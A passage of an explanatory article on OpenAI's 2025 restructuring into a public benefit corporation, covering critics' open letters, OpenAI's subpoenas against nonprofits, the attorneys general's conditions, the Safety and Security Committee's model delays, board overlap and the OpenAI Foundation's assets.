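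Not for Private Gain examined those powers in a follow-up letter in May. Hinton did not sign it. Its five signatories were Hedley, Whitmer, Nathan Calvin of Encode, UCLA law professor Michael Dorff, and Vivian Dong, a colleague of Whitmer's who had not signed the April letter. They called the revised plan a possible "step in the right direction", but said that a PBC director elected by the nonprofit would have to balance the same interests as one elected by investors. The nonprofit could fire directors who put profit first, but their replacements would have the same duties and face the same pressures.

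When the signatories wrote in April, they did not know whether the nonprofit would be able to remove directors. The 15 May letter established that it could do so at any time, which gave it real influence, because directors who can lose their seats have a strong reason to listen. This was still less than the nonprofit's power to run the business under the 2019 structure. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) responded in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that even directors chosen by a nonprofit could lawfully put profit ahead of purpose, and warned that the attorneys general might find themselves "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment".

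### A worked example: delaying a model for safety

Suppose OpenAI has finished a new model, and its tests suggest the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Fixing the problem would take six months and cost investors $5 billion in profit.

Under the 2019 operating agreement, which put the mission ahead of profit, the investors' $5 billion was not in itself a reason to release the model if delaying it would make AGI safer for humanity. The board could consider the money only so far as losing it would harm the mission, for example by leaving OpenAI unable to pay for safety research. Investors would have had little reason to complain, because they had signed agreements that, as OpenAI announced in 2019, put the Charter first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". If the board released the model anyway to protect profits, an attorney general could sue the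 nonprofit's directors for breaching their duty. The suit would not have been easy to win, since the directors could argue that the revenue would serve the mission in the long run.

By contrast, a PBC's directors must balance the $5 billion against the stated public benefit and the interests of people the release could harm, under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. The law treats them as having met their duties if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They could delay the model under that standard, but they could also release it, perhaps with extra monitoring, if they had studied the risk and judged it to be small.

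The public could not challenge either decision. Shareholders could sue over the balancing only if they together owned at least 2% of the company, though a lower threshold could apply if it was listed on a stock exchange. At OpenAI's early 2025 valuation of $300 billion, a 2% stake would have been worth about $6 billion. The April signatories said this left enforcement to shareholders with a financial incentive to favor profit. That criticism was fair for most investors, but under the May plan the nonprofit would itself be a large shareholder and could presumably have sued.

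The first Delaware ruling on PBC directors' duties came on 29 July 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). Shareholders of a private PBC had sued over a financing deal that would raise two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claims. It held that even in a sale of control, a PBC's directors cannot aim only for the best value for shareholders, and it applied the statute's protection for informed, disinterested decisions.

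Although the case was about financing, not safety, it suggests that the April letter went too far in saying that a PBC has "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns". The follow-up letter's suggestion that replacement directors might be required to choose profit also looks doubtful. In the example, the nonprofit could appoint cautious directors, who could lawfully accept the $5 billion loss. But if the directors decided to release the model, the nonprofit might only be able to replace them, possibly after the model was in use.

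The follow-up proposed writing the old priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so that its directors would owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. In October 2025, the attorneys general obtained a version of this that applies only to decisions about safety and security.

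## The August 2025 letter to OpenAI and the terms approved in October 2025

In May 2025 OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would stay in control, but three months later its critics still did not know how much power the nonprofit would have in practice. On 4 August, Hinton and more than 100 other people and organizations asked OpenAI for that information in an open letter, but did not ask anyone to stop the restructuring.

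### Seven questions for OpenAI

Three groups organized the letter: the main writers of Not for Private Gain; the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies; and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California charities, foundations and labor groups. The signatories listed by Encode (2025) included Hart, Lessig and Russell, who had also signed in April. Nine former OpenAI team members signed too, as did Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman. Hinton signed without making a statement of his own, and the press release quoted three of the organizers but not him.

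The signatories called themselves "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission", since that mission is to benefit all of humanity. They complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*). The nonprofit's board also controlled the for-profit, so the same people were deciding what the charity would give up and what the company would gain.

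The letter asked whether OpenAI's mission would still legally come before profit, whether the nonprofit would keep its power over the business, and whether the nonprofit's directors stood to gain financially. It also asked what would happen to profits above the caps, whether OpenAI would sell AGI commercially, and whether it would keep to its Charter. The last question concerned the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary.

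OpenAI had already answered part of this in May, when it said that it would remove the caps and that the nonprofit would appoint the directors of the new public benefit corporation (PBC). Al-Sibai reported no reply to the letter, which OpenAI had no legal duty to answer.

### Subpoenas to the letter's organizers

That month, OpenAI began serving subpoenas on some of the organizers as part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit. A subpoena can require people outside a case to hand over documents. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, each received one in early August. On 19 August a process server came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee.

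Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by October. They included Whitmer's Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the San Francisco Foundation, which is associated with EyesOnOpenAI. Field did not name Hinton as a recipient. But OpenAI wanted the Midas Project's communications about the restructuring, and those included private information about people who had signed the open letter.

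OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company was defending itself against Musk and that Encode had involved itself by filing its amicus brief. He said the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and that Musk could in theory be backing them. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

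Given that brief, it was reasonable to ask whether Musk funded Encode. But OpenAI also asked the Midas Project for the names of all its donors, with dates and amounts, and asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law. Kwon's explanation does not account for the request about SB 53. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding was relevant to the lawsuit. In August a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's takeover bid said the court was reconsidering because of the scope of OpenAI's demands. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

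Encode received its subpoenas around the time of the August letter, so the timing does not show that OpenAI was retaliating for it. The subpoenas were still a burden on small organizations. Johnston, whose group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, said that every insurer he approached afterward refused to cover it.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta's office on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two documents set largely the same conditions. Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring, based on the commitments and information OpenAI had given them, but neither endorsed it as the best way to serve the mission.

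Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit can appoint and remove the PBC's directors, as OpenAI had promised in May. It holds these powers through a special class of shares called Class N. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for the major decisions OpenAI had listed in May and for creating new shares that carry votes on directors. These powers do not depend on the nonprofit's financial stake. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Orson Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board.

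The most important new condition, written into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, requires its directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest". On everything else, they balance the mission against other interests, as the directors of any other PBC do.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee kept its authority to review how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director, but he can attend all the PBC's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

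In the earlier example of a dangerous model, the October terms would bar the PBC's directors from weighing the investors' $5 billion against the danger. If the directors tried to release the model anyway, the committee could stop them. The directors could still argue, as they could under the 2019 structure, that the revenue would serve the mission. They could also dispute what counts as a safety issue, because the memorandum does not define the term.

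The attorneys general also gained new ways to monitor the company. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent.

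The memorandum gives no figure for the nonprofit's stake. OpenAI put it at about 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant entitling the nonprofit to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Delaware Department of Justice had hired a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. This partly answered the complaint that OpenAI was representing both sides of the deal, since an outside adviser had examined the terms on the public's behalf.

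### Which of the six safeguards survived

The table compares the October terms with the 2019 structure. It draws on the California memorandum and on Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which also examined the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

| Safeguard | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Weakened | Applies only to safety and security decisions |
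| Leaders have a fiduciary duty to the charitable purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Weakened | Still covers the nonprofit's directors, but they no longer manage the business |
| Profit caps, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Lost | The nonprofit has a stake of about 26% and a warrant instead |
| A commitment to a majority-independent board | Kept | The PBC's board decides which of its directors are independent |
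| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit | Lost | Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI |
| The stop-and-assist commitment | Kept in wording, weakened in force | The PBC must publish and use the Charter, but the commitment is not in its certificate |

The officials' summaries also leave out a limit on the nonprofit's control. Not for Private Gain found that the PBC's shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Investors could use this power to remove a director they thought too cautious, but the nonprofit would choose the replacement, and its 26% of the shares makes a two-thirds vote harder to reach.

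It is hard to estimate what losing the profit caps cost the nonprofit, because OpenAI has not disclosed enough about them. If the caps had applied to the first $1 trillion of payouts, for example, the nonprofit would have received 2% of payouts up to that amount, based on its reported stake in 2023, and everything above it. On total payouts of $500 billion, it would have received $10 billion under the old terms, compared with $130 billion from a 26% stake. On $10 trillion, it would have received about $9 trillion, compared with $2.6 trillion now. Under this assumption, and ignoring the warrant and any dilution of the stake, the old terms are better for the nonprofit once total payouts pass about $1.3 trillion.

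The nonprofit gave up most of its claim on profits in an extreme outcome for a much larger share of profits in ordinary ones. That is a good trade if many companies share the profits from AGI, as Altman expected when he announced the end of the caps, but a poor one if a single company captures most of them, which is the possibility the caps were meant to address.

The warrant might restore some of the loss, but it also gives the nonprofit a reason to want fast growth. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a $500 billion valuation, so a tenfold rise would take the company to around $5 trillion. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that this incentive could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. The stake alone creates a similar incentive, although the committee's members are legally required to ignore it.

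Not for Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin signed that assessment, but Hinton did not, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on the final terms.

### The Safety and Security Committee's first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers came from Musk's trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not for Private Gain (2026), which quoted the testimony in a September report on OpenAI's compliance, found it encouraging but noted that the details were missing. Kolter gave no dates in the quoted answer, and the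 committee had held its authority since September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the restructuring. How long they lasted and what they cost are also unclear.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident involving its own models, the biggest test of the new oversight so far. Not for Private Gain could not determine from public information whether the committee had any part in the decisions that preceded the incident.

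Not for Private Gain also found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit was never supposed to carry out itself. But he did not mention the nonprofit's most important safety role, which is its power to halt a release.

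OpenAI acted on some of its safety commitments. It paused part of its training and testing work when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability. However, its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025. The framework set no safeguards for models at that level and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would update the framework.

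Not for Private Gain assessed OpenAI on 20 commitments, rating it compliant on five and presuming it compliant on eight more. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three: considering only the mission on safety issues, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Not for Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring, but it did not allege a clear breach of any commitment. Many of its ratings are presumptions because OpenAI has not published the documents needed to check them, including the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

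Critics also objected when OpenAI dropped a reference to safety from its mission statement. In Fortune (2026), the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim wrote that OpenAI was "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products". The change matters less legally than his criticism suggests, because the attorneys general held OpenAI to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and added a separate rule on safety decisions.

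Lévesque (2026) argues more broadly in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies all resolve conflicts "in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal structure. The two delays are only slight evidence against this, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company gave up anything significant by accepting them.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the PBC's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director. In July 2026 it appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Not for Private Gain noted that each ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's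 board alone.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, called this "the bare minimum". By then, two of the nonprofit's 11 directors were independent of the PBC's board. If removing a PBC director takes a simple majority of six votes, at least four would have to come from members of the PBC's board. The nonprofit's power to replace the company's leadership therefore depends largely on whether directors will act against their own colleagues.

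The overlap causes less trouble on safety, where the directors must consider only the mission on either board, than on decisions such as lobbying or choosing business partners, where their duties differ between the boards. *OpenAI Report Card* pointed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. It also noted that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These ties show why it matters that the PBC's board judges its own members' independence, though they do not prove that anyone made an improper decision.

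### The nonprofit's $167 billion and OpenAI's first mission report

The restructuring greatly increased the assets of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The year-end total consisted of $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, and it made the foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

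The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets. That comparison is a little unfair, since it had held its new stake for only two months. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, still less than 1% of those assets. A private foundation would have to pay out about 5%, or more than $8 billion. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy explains that the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a foundation and has no minimum payout. Much larger grants would probably require it to sell shares or borrow against them, because almost all its wealth is in OpenAI.

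By early September 2026, OpenAI had not published its first required annual report on its progress toward the mission. Not for Private Gain expected it in late October, around the anniversary of the restructuring. The group wanted OpenAI to define "safety and security", explain when the committee had delayed models, and describe how it would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment. It also asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit would keep its Class N powers after the company sold shares to the public, which it reportedly planned to do in 2027 or sooner.
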